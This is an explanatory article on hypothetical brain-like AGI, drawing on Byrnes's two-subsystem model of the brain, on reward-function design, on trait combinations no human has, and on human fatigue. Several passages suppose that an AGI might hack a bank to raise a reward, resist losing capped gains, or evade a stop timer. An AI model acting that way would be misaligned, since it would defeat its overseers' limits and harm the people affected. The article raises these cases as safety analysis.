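# Brain-like AGI with combinations of traits that no human has

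## What brain-like AGI is and how its motives would be set

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn, plan and acquire motives by the same principles as the human brain. "General" means that the system could solve unfamiliar problems and complete long projects, as people and groups of people do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has developed the idea in most detail. Some other authors call it "neuromorphic AGI". Byrnes counts a system as brain-like whether engineers reverse-engineer the brain's methods or arrive at the same methods independently. They would not need to copy a brain neuron by neuron.

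Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so claims about how one would behave are inferred from neuroscience, machine learning and what people are like. The builders would not need to reproduce a whole person. They could copy the parts of the brain that learn, and leave out or replace the parts that make people care about things. The result could have human-style intelligence and a mixture of traits that no person has ever had.

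### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, and a piece of code called the reward function scores the outcome with a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that whatever led to high rewards becomes more likely.

The reward rule for a chess program can be very short: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The hard part is learning which moves tend to lead to a win forty turns later. A common solution is to learn an estimate of how much reward is still to come from each position, and to correct it whenever things turn out better or worse than predicted. The difference between what was predicted and what happened is the reward-prediction error. Some dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that closely parallels this error, as Adam Marblestone recalls in an essay for *Asterisk*, and the parallel helped establish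 reinforcement learning as a model of how animals learn.

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program also learns a model of how the world works, so it can test actions in that model before taking them. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes argues that the human brain runs a variant of this method that nobody has invented yet.

### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

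Byrnes (2026), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, locates the brain's reward function by sorting brain parts according to whether they have to learn before they are useful.

According to Byrnes, more than 90% of the brain by volume has to learn. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem, and it includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are no better than random, like those of an untrained artificial neural network. Genes supply its learning rules, large-scale wiring and learning rates, but none of its content (*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. "Learning from scratch" in the brain*, 2026).

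The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Genes build its circuits, which work from birth. Some of them drive behaviour directly. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead, often a bird of prey, and directly triggers a circuit for running away. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would probably be killed first. Other circuits send training signals to the Learning Subsystem, the most important of which is reward. The circuits that issue reward or punishment are innate drives, and together they make up the brain's reward function. Human and squirrel cortexes are similar learners, but they end up with very different skills because their reward functions differ. In Byrnes's deliberately crude example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

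When the body runs short of nutrients, for example, cells in the hypothalamus produce the sensation of hunger, slow growth, lower fertility and reduce sensitivity to pain. They also make getting food rewarding. A newborn's cortex has no concept of food. The baby sucks by reflex, milk arrives, an innate taste circuit in the brainstem detects something nourishing, and reward follows. After many feeds, the baby's learning circuits predict the reward from whatever comes before it, such as the sight of the bottle or the sound of someone in the kitchen.

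An adult who is hungry in a strange city remembers a noodle bar two streets away and finds the thought attractive, though nothing in the hypothalamus encodes noodle bars, streets or money. Byrnes uses the term Thought Assessors for the learned predictors that connect such thoughts to the brain's innate signals. As Marblestone describes the theory, each one starts with inputs from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one particular signal from the Steering Subsystem. Inputs that improve the prediction stay connected, and the others fade. One of these predictors estimates how rewarding a thought is overall, so the plan to walk to the noodle bar scores well before any food appears.

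Genes therefore supply drives, and learning turns them into specific desires, such as wanting to eat at a particular restaurant or get out of debt. Byrnes thinks every human motive arises this way, including compassion and the love of justice, which he says develop from innate social instincts through a lifetime of learning. This is a bigger step than the claim about hunger. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, parenting and sociability, and Byrnes expects the same in humans, but the specific human circuits remain a conjecture.

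### A slot that programmers can fill

In a brain, evolution wrote the reward function. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write it, and the learning algorithm would accept whatever they wrote. Byrnes speaks of a "reward function slot" in the source code. Machine learning already works this way: one algorithm becomes good at chess with one reward function and good at Go with another. Byrnes sorts what could go into the slot as follows:

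- drives without which the system would never become intelligent, probably including curiosity and perhaps a pull towards human speech and activity
- everything else in the human set, from hunger, pain and disgust to the social instincts
- drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell.

Social instincts are optional on this list because people differ widely in them and are still generally intelligent. A designer can therefore choose a system's capability and its motives largely separately.

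The qualifier "largely" is needed for two reasons. First, a learner needs some reward to learn from. If the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, always returned zero, the program would play random moves forever. Second, a new system would probably need curiosity at the start, though Byrnes thinks its builders could switch that drive off once the system had learned that seeking information is useful.

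The other, more troublesome reason is that programmers choose the code in the slot, but the motives that develop from it may not be the ones they intended. Suppose they want an AGI that does whatever its supervisor wants. "What my supervisor wants" is a learned concept somewhere in an enormous, unlabelled store of knowledge that the system built for itself, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that refers to it. Programmers can easily write one that refers to a bank balance, but an AGI that gets reward when the balance rises may discover that borrowing the money, or hacking the bank, works as well as earning it.

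Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur, holds a similar two-part view of the brain but draws a much more reassuring conclusion. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world and has no goals of its own, so a machine copy of it would be about as dangerous as a map. Byrnes accepts the premise but replies that nobody plans to build only the world model. An AGI needs motives to do anything useful, and the danger depends on what those motives are. Byrnes has the stronger argument on this point.

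Byrnes also predicts that developers who carry on as they do now will build in the drives that intelligence requires, plus whatever reward makes the system perform its task. Working out human social instincts is difficult, and a developer can reach AGI without doing it. Radically nonhuman motives would then be the normal outcome. This prediction is about researchers' incentives, so it could be wrong even if the neuroscience is right.

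### Who disputes the neuroscience

The claim that the cortex learns from scratch has serious opponents. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that natural selection built specialised modules into the mind, and Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model cognition as probabilistic programs take a related view. People who talk of "evolutionary pretraining" also disagree, because they think the cortex starts life with useful behaviour already in place. Byrnes lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter of the claim, and Hawkins and the AI researcher Dileep George as probable supporters. This division into camps is Byrnes's own, and he calls it a caricature. He thinks most neuroscientists have never considered the question in this form.

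Some of the evidence comes from newborns. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Such findings are hard to interpret because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and specialists still disagree about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. The size of the genome provides separate evidence. The adult cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each one's connections. If the fine wiring is random, the circuits downstream of it can only become useful by learning.

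Marblestone also cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if the brain's special-purpose machinery had evolved in those regions, although the variety of cell types does not show what the cells compute. Marblestone is sympathetic to the theory but describes it as "far from validated in its details".

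The division into two parts also resembles the "triune brain", the discredited theory that evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes agrees that this theory is wrong, and holds that the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both subsystems, which then evolved side by side.

If Pinker's camp is right that the cortex has built-in social content, engineers who copied the cortex would copy some of that content too. They then couldn't remove or swap motives as cleanly as they could if motives sat in a separate slot.

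### Who is working on it, and how it differs from language models

Several well-funded groups now study the brain as a route to AGI. In December 2025 Astera, a California foundation where Byrnes also works, launched a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao with at least $600 million over ten years (Astera, 2025). Two months later it hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead its AGI research. Astera is committing over $1 billion to that effort in the coming decade, according to McCaleb's *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026). Flourish, a start-up backed by Jeff Bezos, raised $500 million in June 2026 to map real neurons and their connections in search of the brain's "core algorithm". It hopes to run its system on 20 to 50 watts, about what a laptop draws. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) noted that the company had not yet shown a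 working system that matched its ambitions.

Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs is a looser fit, since LeCun does not set out to copy brain circuits. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he was seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion to build "world models", AI systems that understand physics and keep a persistent memory. The design in LeCun's lecture slides (2026) uses such a model to predict the results of possible actions, then searches for actions that meet an objective within safety guardrails. The design combines a learned model with an objective from the programmers, and Marblestone sees substantial overlap between it and Byrnes's picture.

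These projects work mostly on the learning half. The research problems in Astera's *Neuro-AI* include continual learning, planning and how an agent connects a rare reward with the actions that earned it, but none is about which drives the agent should have. McCaleb hopes that biological principles will yield systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". If Byrnes is right, a brain-like learner would reproduce human ways of thinking but not human motives.

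Today's language models get their behaviour differently. Developers first train them to predict the next word across a vast body of human writing, which is a form of imitation, and then adjust them, partly with reinforcement learning. By learning to continue text as a person would, a model also picks up a good deal of human courtesy. A brain-like AGI would gain only knowledge from watching people. Someone who watches a burglar learns how burglary is done, but whether they copy it depends on what they want. Language models also normally stop learning when their training ends, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran.

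Byrnes concludes that the comparatively good behaviour of language models is no evidence about brain-like AGI. He also expects AGI to come from brain-like designs rather than from language models. LeCun agrees at least about language models. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience there that large language models are not the future of AI. Many AI researchers disagree, and if language models do lead to AGI, Byrnes's theory will have little to contribute to AI safety, as Marblestone concedes.

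### Two routes to a safe system

If someone builds a brain-like AGI, Byrnes sees two broad ways to make it safe. One is "controlled AGI", in which the designers decide what the system should aim at, such as inventing a solar cell without catastrophic side effects. They use the reward function and other tools, such as methods for inspecting what the system has learned, to produce that aim.

The other is "social-instinct AGI", in which the designers learn how the drives behind human compassion and fairness work, improve the set where they can, build it into the system, and let the system form its own goals. They would trust those goals because of where they came from, much as people trust a friend of good character without knowing all the friend's plans.

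The two approaches can be combined, with designers fixing most of the system's aims and adding social instincts as a backup. Byrnes is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, because decent people exist and there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. But no one has yet worked out the brain circuits behind these instincts, and Byrnes would not want to copy all of them. He would probably leave out the drives behind rage, schadenfreude and the lust for power.

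Those edits make the human example harder to use. Everything we know about compassion comes from minds that also got tired, had once been children and, in most cases, were capable of spite. A designer might keep the compassion, delete the spite, add ten times as many simulated neurons as a skull could hold and run the system without sleep. Much of that mind would be of human origin, but no one has observed a mind like it, so it is unclear what we can predict about it.

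## What it means for a combination of traits never to occur in humans

A mind can have a combination of traits that no human has ever had, even if each trait on its own has occurred in some human. For example, some adults have grown taller than 2.5 metres and some have weighed less than 10 kilograms, but nobody has been both that tall and that light. Each figure is within its single-trait range, the span of values measured across humans for one trait, but the pair is outside the joint range, the set of trait combinations found in actual humans.

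On a graph of height against weight, the range of adult heights and the range of adult weights define a rectangle. The points for real people form a slanting cloud inside it, and the corner for very tall, very light adults is empty. With n traits, the rectangle becomes an n-dimensional box, R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ, where each Rᵢ is the range of one trait. The joint range, meaning the set of combinations that occur in people, is a subset of this box, and usually a small one.

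Anyone claiming that a combination of traits never occurs in humans has to say which traits count and how finely to measure them, because everyone is unique when described in enough detail. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) uses this kind of detail to prove that there are infinitely many possible minds: take a mind whose favourite number is N, copy it, change the favourite number to N + 1, and repeat. Nearly all of the resulting minds differ from every person's, but nothing of interest follows from that. The list of traits that count should include only those that affect what a mind is likely to do.

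Even with a sensible list, a combination can be missing for at least four reasons:

- one of the traits has a value that no human reaches
- the traits are compatible, but too few people have lived for all of them to have met in one person
- a shared cause, such as a gene or a step in development, ties the traits together
- the design splits a mechanism that humans have whole.

Several of these can apply to the same design, and they justify different conclusions about it.

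### Values that no human reaches

A mind with ten times as many simulated neurons as a human skull could hold is outside the range of trait combinations found in humans, whatever its other traits are. Humans don't have brains that large because the head has to pass through a birth canal and the brain has to run on food. Neither limit applies to a data centre, so we can't infer from the absence of such brains in humans whether the larger mind would work or what it would want.

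To predict how an AGI with such a combination of traits would behave, we have to extrapolate from humans. Suppose psychologists found that cleverer people tend to be slightly kinder. Their data would come from people with roughly similar numbers of neurons, so they could not tell whether the trend would continue or reverse at ten times that number.

### Combinations that nobody happened to have

Some combinations have never occurred only because too few people have lived. Suppose that 37 independent yes-or-no traits describe a mind. Each trait doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2³⁷, or about 137 billion. The Population Reference Bureau estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. At least 20 billion combinations would therefore never have occurred, even if no two people had shared a combination.

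In practice, many people would share a combination, so more combinations would be missing. If each trait is as likely to be present as absent, about 43% of the combinations, or 59 billion, would be missing. Some would be missing even if there were fewer combinations than people. With 32 such traits, every combination would almost certainly have occurred by now, but with 33, about 10,000 would be missing.

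When traits are rare, it takes far fewer of them to form a combination that probably no human has ever had. Six independent traits that each occur in one person in a hundred would occur together in one person in a trillion. The chance that anyone has ever had all six is about 11%.

The headcount is rough. PRB calls the calculation "part science and part art", because no demographic data exist for more than 99% of the time humans have been around, and it suspects that its total is somewhat low. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* calls 117 billion far too small. A bigger total would hardly change the argument, since doubling the number of people would cover the combinations of only one more yes-or-no trait. PRB also puts life expectancy at birth at only about ten years for most of human history, so a great many of the 117 billion died before they could show any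 adult trait, which is a reason to use a smaller number.

If a combination of traits is missing from humans by chance, its absence reflects only how few people have lived and gives no reason to think the combination would be unstable or hard to build. Evidence from humans also applies better to such a combination than to ones missing for other reasons, because each of its traits has worked in people.

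Traits that occur independently of each other can still interact in their effects on behavior. Fearlessness and a tendency to hold grudges might be unrelated across the population, but a person with both might do things that neither trait would lead anyone to expect. With six or 37 traits there are many more such interactions, and nobody has observed all of those traits together.

### Traits that a shared cause ties together

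Limbs are a standard example from biology. Natural selection might favour a limb that is both very long and very thin, but the embryo may be unable to grow one. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* (Salazar-Ciudad, 2021) explains that evolution may then produce limbs that are long but not so thin, or thin but not so long. Length and thickness depend on the growth of the same tissue, so they do not vary independently.

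Salazar-Ciudad also warns against inferring too much from missing forms. Infinitely many forms have never been observed, and asking why one is missing makes sense only if there was some reason to expect it. Similarly, a missing combination of mental traits is evidence that the traits are linked only if some people would have had it without the link, so an estimate is needed of how common it would have been.

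Statisticians make such estimates with the Mahalanobis distance, written D, which measures how far a set of scores lies from the average while allowing for correlations between them. Neuropsychologists use it to judge how unusual a patient's whole profile of test results is, and this was the problem that prompted Elfadaly, Garthwaite and Crawford (2016), in *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index*. To apply it to two traits, first standardise them, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone scores x on one trait and y on the other, and the correlation between the traits is r, then

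D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

A person who is two standard deviations above average on one trait and two below on the other has x = 2 and y = −2. Neither score is very rare by itself, since about one person in 44 scores at least that high on any given trait, and as many score at least that low. If the traits are uncorrelated, D² is (4 + 4) / 1 = 8. If their correlation is 0.8, the numerator is 4 + 6.4 + 4 = 14.4 and the denominator is 0.36, so D² is 40.

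Converting D² into a share of the population requires assuming that the traits follow a joint normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several traits. D² then follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per trait. For two traits, the share of people at least a distance D from the average is e^(−D²/2).

| Scores x and y | Correlation r | D² | Share of people at least this far from the average |
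|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 0 | 8 | 1.8% |
| 2 and −2 | 0.8 | 40 | 2 in a billion |
| 2 and 2 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 11% |

If two traits have a correlation of 0.8, a person who is high on both is not unusual, but a person who is high on one and equally low on the other is extremely rare. The 0.8 is illustrative and isn't measured from any pair of human traits.

The last column includes people who are unusual in any direction. Fewer people have the specific mismatch of at least +2 on one named trait and at most −2 on the other. If the traits are uncorrelated, about one person in 1,900 has it, or some 4 million people alive today. If the correlation is 0.8, the share falls to roughly 5 in a trillion, so we would expect less than one such person in 117 billion births. A strong correlation can therefore make a combination absent in humans even if millions of people would have it were the traits uncorrelated.

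These tiny fractions are accurate only if the traits still follow a bell curve so far from the average, and nobody has enough data to check that. Suppose one person in a million has a condition that removes the correlation between the two traits. One in 1,900 of them would have the mismatch. That would add about 60 people over human history, a hundred times as many as the bell curve predicts. This is one reason rare medical conditions are so informative about which traits can occur without each other.

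Sampling also introduces error, because psychologists have to estimate the averages and correlations from a limited number of people. In simulations, Elfadaly and colleagues found that the usual chi-square shortcut is biased when the sample is small or moderate, and that in most cases it made a profile look rarer than it was.

If no human has a combination of traits that chance would have produced in millions of people, something about how humans develop or live probably prevents it. Whether an AI, which engineers do not grow from an embryo, would face the same constraint depends on what causes the constraint. Imagine that everyone who planned far ahead was also anxious. The correlation alone would not show why. If one gene happened to affect both traits, engineers could build a system that plans ahead without anxiety. But if people became anxious because planning made them notice more dangers,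 an artificial planner with any aversion to danger might become anxious too.

If every human who plans far ahead were also anxious, builders might still be able to make an AGI that plans far ahead without anxiety, but they could rely less on evidence from humans. Everything psychologists had learned about long-range planning would have come from anxious planners, and nobody would know how much of those planners' good judgement was due to worry.

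### Mechanisms that the design splits

Sometimes a designer copies only part of a mechanism. Hunger, for instance, makes food rewarding and dulls pain. A designer could make recharging rewarding to a robot when its battery is low, but leave out the effect on pain.

The missing part may have mattered, because a starving animal that felt pain at full strength might rest an injured leg when it should be looking for food. A robot with only half of the mechanism might stay still to protect a damaged joint until its battery ran out. Studying people with normal hunger would not reveal this risk, because the two effects occur together in them.

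The absence of a combination of traits in humans is evidence that human biology does not easily separate the parts of the mechanism that an engineer wants to separate. Doing so may still be possible. But there are no known human examples of one part working without the other, so evidence has to come from tests of the design itself, or from animals in which experimenters have disabled one part.

A designer who has to split a single mechanism is in a worse position than one who has to separate two traits that merely share a cause. Long-range planning and anxiety would each still be a complete trait that people have always had, whereas half a hunger circuit would be something new. It can be hard to tell which problem a designer faces. For example, a designer who wanted compassion without spite could not yet be sure whether they were separate mechanisms or two outputs of the same one.

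### What biologists make of empty regions

Palaeontologists faced the same puzzle with seashells. In 1966 David Raup found that a few numbers could describe almost any coiled shell: the shape of the curve that traces it out, how fast that curve expands, how much successive turns overlap, and where they lie relative to the axis. By varying these numbers on an analog computer, Raup could draw shells that no animal had ever grown. The full range of forms that a set of parameters can generate is called a theoretical morphospace.

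Raup (1966), in *Geometric analysis of shell coiling*, represented the possible shells as a solid block by taking three of the parameters at a time. He found that real species occupied certain regions of the block and left others empty, rather than being scattered at random. McGhee (2010), in *Evolutionary constraint in theoretical morphospace*, describes the amount of empty space as one of the surprises of this research.

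*Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* quotes a passage in which Raup assumed that the parameters were independent and that all combinations of them were possible. That was true of the drawings, but a snail might not be able to grow every shell that could be drawn. Similarly, a programmer can set the design parameters of a brain-like AGI to any combination of numbers, but the resulting program might not develop into a working mind.

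*Theoretical morphospace and optimality* gives three explanations for vacant regions: evolution has not had time to reach them, no biological process can build the form, or the form would work badly and natural selection removes it. The lack of time resembles the shortage of people, and the limits on building resemble a shared cause in development, but selection is an additional explanation. According to *Network morphospace* (Avena-Koenigsberger, Goñi and colleagues, 2015), Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, thought most possible combinations of genes do not exist because an organism with them would leave no descendants.

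Natural selection could also explain why some combinations of traits never occur in humans, and an AGI designer would need to know why those combinations failed. If one is missing because the gene responsible also stops the heart from forming, that problem wouldn't affect software. But if it is missing because a child with those traits would never learn anything, an AGI with the same traits would probably fail in the same way.

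How empty a space looks also depends on how its boundaries are chosen. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) compared the outlines of 944 specimens from 839 living species, from bacteria to trees, with 15,389 artificial shapes. The organisms filled about 0.04% of the space that the artificial shapes covered. Dera and colleagues attribute this to physical, metabolic and developmental limits, but note that other ways of generating shapes could make the space larger still. (They do not count it as a classical theoretical morphospace, because its measurements describe shapes without generating them.) A claim that humans occupy some tiny percentage of all possible minds would face the same difficulty, and there is much less agreement about what to measure in minds.

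### The space of possible minds

The computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed mapping the possible kinds of mind in a 1984 paper, "The structure of the space of possible minds", which Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to list what animals and machines can do and work out which mechanisms explain the differences, instead of looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. The result would have many divisions and extremes: "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who has taken up Sloman's phrase, includes in the space minds that are possible but have never occurred (Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*).

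Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used the idea as a warning in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), which describes humanity as a tiny dot on a huge map of possible minds. Yudkowsky argues that a trillion bits can specify about 2 to the power of a trillion different minds, so any claim that all minds behave in a certain way has that many chances to be false. He thinks people ignore this because they imagine themselves in the machine's place and ask what they would do.

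The counting argument works against claims about all minds but is much weaker against claims about a particular design, because the size of the space of possible minds does not determine how similar two neighbouring designs are. Yudkowsky accepts that humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture. A brain-like AGI would share part of that architecture, so it would not be a random design from that space, and some of what people know about human learning should apply to it. It is harder to say how much applies to its motives. Yudkowsky advises reasoning from what a given mind is made of to what it will do, which is sensible for any design.

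Recent attempts to fill in the map are still rough. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) placed cells, insect colonies, robots, humans and human-AI pairs on three charts and found clusters with large voids between them. They attribute the voids to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of current engineering. They regard the empty regions on their chart of simple organisms without neurons mainly as things that neither evolution nor engineers have made yet. Their axes only rank systems and have no fixed units, so nobody could calculate a D² from them.

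An empty region of possibilities can fill quickly. For decades, for example, almost no machine could hold a long, flexible conversation with a person about abstract subjects, because nobody knew how to build one that could. That changed when large language models arrived.

Raup was able to describe shells with a few independent dimensions because coiling follows simple geometry. Earlier researchers had struggled to find such dimensions, as Solé recounts in *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual*. No one has found a comparably short list of numbers that generates minds, so for now the joint range depends on which traits an investigator chooses to include.

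### Testing the definition on hard cases

Savants have an outstanding skill in a narrow field, such as music or working out the weekday of any date, and serious difficulties elsewhere. Their combinations of traits belong to the joint range, which includes every combination that some human has had, however large its D². A single savant is enough to refute the claim that an exceptional memory requires high general intelligence. But that savant is evidence only for their own combination of traits, not for a machine that combines the same memory with ordinary social ease and no need for routine.

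If a child is born with a mutation that nobody has had before and grows up with a new combination of traits as a result, the joint range expands to include that combination. Any description of the joint range therefore needs a date. PRB's figures imply about 140 million births a year between 2010 and 2022, and each birth could add to the range. Mutations can also separate parts of a mechanism that seemed indivisible. A few people are born with a genetic fault that leaves them intensely hungry however much they eat, so a living person can want food without being satisfied by eating it. Any claim that a mechanism is always intact in humans is therefore provisional.

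Other traits have no human scale. Solé and colleagues point out that engineers can copy, pause and reset an artificial system without any loss to it. Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggested mapping abilities by using numbers for those people can measure, a weaker-to-stronger ranking for those they can only compare, and yes or no for the rest. Every human scores "no" on "can be restored from a backup", so a system that scores "yes" has a value no human has. D² can't measure the distance from "no" to "yes" because humans don't vary on this trait, so its standard deviation is zero and can't serve as a unit.

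Human brains presumably have something that corresponds to the learning rate a programmer would set in a brain-like AGI, but no one has measured it in the same units. A human range exists, but its limits are unknown, so we can't assume that a given setting falls inside it.

Yampolskiy observes that the same person acts very differently when drunk, in pain or short of sleep, and suggests treating each state as, in effect, a different mind. If the joint range includes such temporary states, it must also specify how long they last. Plenty of people can concentrate for an hour without tiring, but nobody can do so for a week without rest, so a machine that never tires would fall outside the human range only over the longer period.

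## High intelligence without fatigue, sleep or ageing

A brain-like AGI would get several non-human traits from running on computers, whatever its reward function. It could work for weeks without rest, think faster than a person and simulate more neurons than fit in a skull, and its owners could make exact copies of it. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys such traits in both AGIs and "uploads", hypothetical human minds transferred to software.

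A mind that thought 10% faster than a person would gain more than a month of thinking time every year. Software also has no body to wear out. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, and a mind running at ten times human speed would have that much experience after little more than 12. A brain-like AGI would continue learning throughout, so its motives could keep changing for longer than anyone has observed in a person.

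Adding neurons would have a different effect from adding speed. Extra processors speed up only the part of a task that can be divided among them. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors make the whole program at most 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. With f = 0.9, ten processors run it at most about 5.3 times as fast as one. Sotala suggests that the extra capacity might instead act like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision. Brain size correlates with intelligence in rats, in humans and across species, which is some reason to expect a benefit.

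Sotala describes Carl Shulman's suggestion for getting around fatigue, which is to copy an upload while it is rested and motivated, run the copy until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved version. Each copy would still tire, but the work would continue without a break. The designers of an AGI could more simply leave out boredom and fatigue from the start, though this might lose something useful, depending on what fatigue is for.

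### Why people tire

Professional chess players typically start making avoidable mistakes after four or five hours of play, and researchers disagree about why. The evidence has not held up well for an older theory that self-control drains a general supply of energy, such as blood glucose.

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, argue that people can feel tired without having run out of anything. The mental machinery for demanding work can handle only a few tasks at a time, so using it for one task means giving up the next-best use. Economists call this an opportunity cost. According to Kurzban and colleagues, the feeling of effort is how people experience that cost, and it prompts them to put less into the task. The next-best use may simply be daydreaming, which is always available and immediately rewarding. According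 to *Feeling the force*, the theory predicts that people will tire of a task if its reward stays the same as the hours pass.

The theory fits the finding that exhausted people often perform better when someone raises the reward. It fits burnout and depression less well, because in these conditions fatigue stops people from enjoying the alternatives it should steer them towards. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) raises another difficulty. In an N-back test, people watch a stream of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They find 3-back more effortful than 2-back, although they could be doing the same other things in either case. The theory can explain this if the harder version leaves less spare capacity for daydreaming, but Otto and colleagues worry that this makes "opportunity cost" too flexible.

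A rival account holds that hard thinking produces something the brain has to clear away. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, tested this on 40 people who each did 6.25 hours of mental tasks in a day. Twenty-four did hard versions, including a 3-back test, and 16 did easy versions, including a 1-back test. Both groups also classified letters by a rule that depended on the letter's colour, which changed 12 times in 24 trials for the hard group but only once for the easy group.

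After each block of trials, the participants made four choices between a small reward with a minor drawback and €50 with a bigger one. The bigger drawback was a longer wait, half an hour of extra mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a greater risk of getting nothing.

Both groups kept their accuracy above 80% all day, and their reports of tiredness rose at about the same rate. But the hard group increasingly took the smaller reward to avoid waiting or effort, while the easy group did not. Attitudes to risk did not change in the same way. So the hard work seems to have reduced people's willingness to wait or make an effort, rather than their ability to do the tasks.

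Brain scans showed that, by the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to excite one another, in a region of the prefrontal cortex involved in mental control. Glutamate levels in the visual cortex did not differ between the groups. Wiehler and colleagues propose that glutamate accumulates during hard thinking, and that the brain makes further control harder to limit the buildup. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The difference also arose mainly because glutamate fell in the easy group, whereas they had expected it to rise in the hard group.

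Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, calculates that the difference in glutamate, about 10% or roughly 1 millimolar averaged over the tissue, was far too big to be a build-up outside the cells, where glutamate can be toxic. The space between cells makes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimolar, around a hundred times the level that kills neurons within minutes. Möller thinks hard thinking might instead exhaust some resource, which Wiehler and colleagues had also considered.

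The change in people's choices is therefore better established than the chemistry behind it. It also matched the result of an earlier experiment by the same laboratory. Otto and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists still do not agree on why mental effort feels unpleasant.

If fatigue comes from the chemistry of neurons, software would not have it. If it signals opportunity costs, a brain-like AGI might still need something similar. Otto and colleagues describe how brains reuse the same internal representations for many tasks, which helps them generalise but makes simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. An AGI that learned in this way would also have to choose what to think about, even with plenty of hardware. Without a signal that its attention would be better spent elsewhere, it might spend a month refining an unneeded proof. But the signal would not have to grow stronger through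 the day or go away after a night's rest.

### Whether tiredness and satiety hold people back

Tiredness and satiety limit how far people pursue their goals. Someone obsessed with money still has to sleep, and food loses its appeal after a large meal. One worry is that a mind that never tires might pursue its goals further. The experiment by Wiehler and colleagues gives this some support, since tired people passed up larger rewards that required patience or work. A mind without fatigue might be as willing to take on a long, laborious plan in its hundredth hour of work as in its first.

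But fatigue is a weak limit on people with strong motives. Participants in the experiment earned money for correct answers, and Wiehler and colleagues think this is why they stayed accurate even as mental effort became harder to sustain. If so, fatigue restrains people less when they care more about what they are doing. It also wears off overnight, so people can pursue the same ambition for decades. Organisations get round it by working in shifts, and armies have conquered countries even though their soldiers needed sleep.

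Satiety can be a firmer limit, but only for some drives. A full stomach makes food less rewarding, but many people keep wanting money or status long after they have more than they need. An AGI that got reward whenever a bank balance rose would never be sated unless its programmers added a stopping point.

Designers could add a limit directly. The reward could stop increasing at a million dollars, or the computer could halt the program after eight hours. Either limit would be better than human tiredness in one respect, because a bigger prize would not weaken it. But limiting working time does not limit results. In eight hours, a mind running at 100 times human speed would do 800 hours of thinking, or about 20 working weeks. If the reward were capped instead, an AGI that had its million dollars would still have a reason to protect the money, and might go to great lengths to make sure nobody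 could take it.

Tired people usually want to rest, but an AGI with a timer set to stop it might want to finish its task and look for a way around the timer. Designers could try to give the AGI an innate drive that makes long periods of work unpleasant, so that it learns to want rest. This would be closer to human tiredness, though people sometimes override their own drive to rest by drinking coffee.

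Sleep may be harder to leave out than fatigue. A short night typically causes memory problems, which suggests that sleep supports learning as well as the body. Nobody knows whether a brain-like learning algorithm would need time offline for the same purpose. If it did, its designers might be able to run that phase much faster than a brain does, or let copies take turns going offline.

### People who need little sleep

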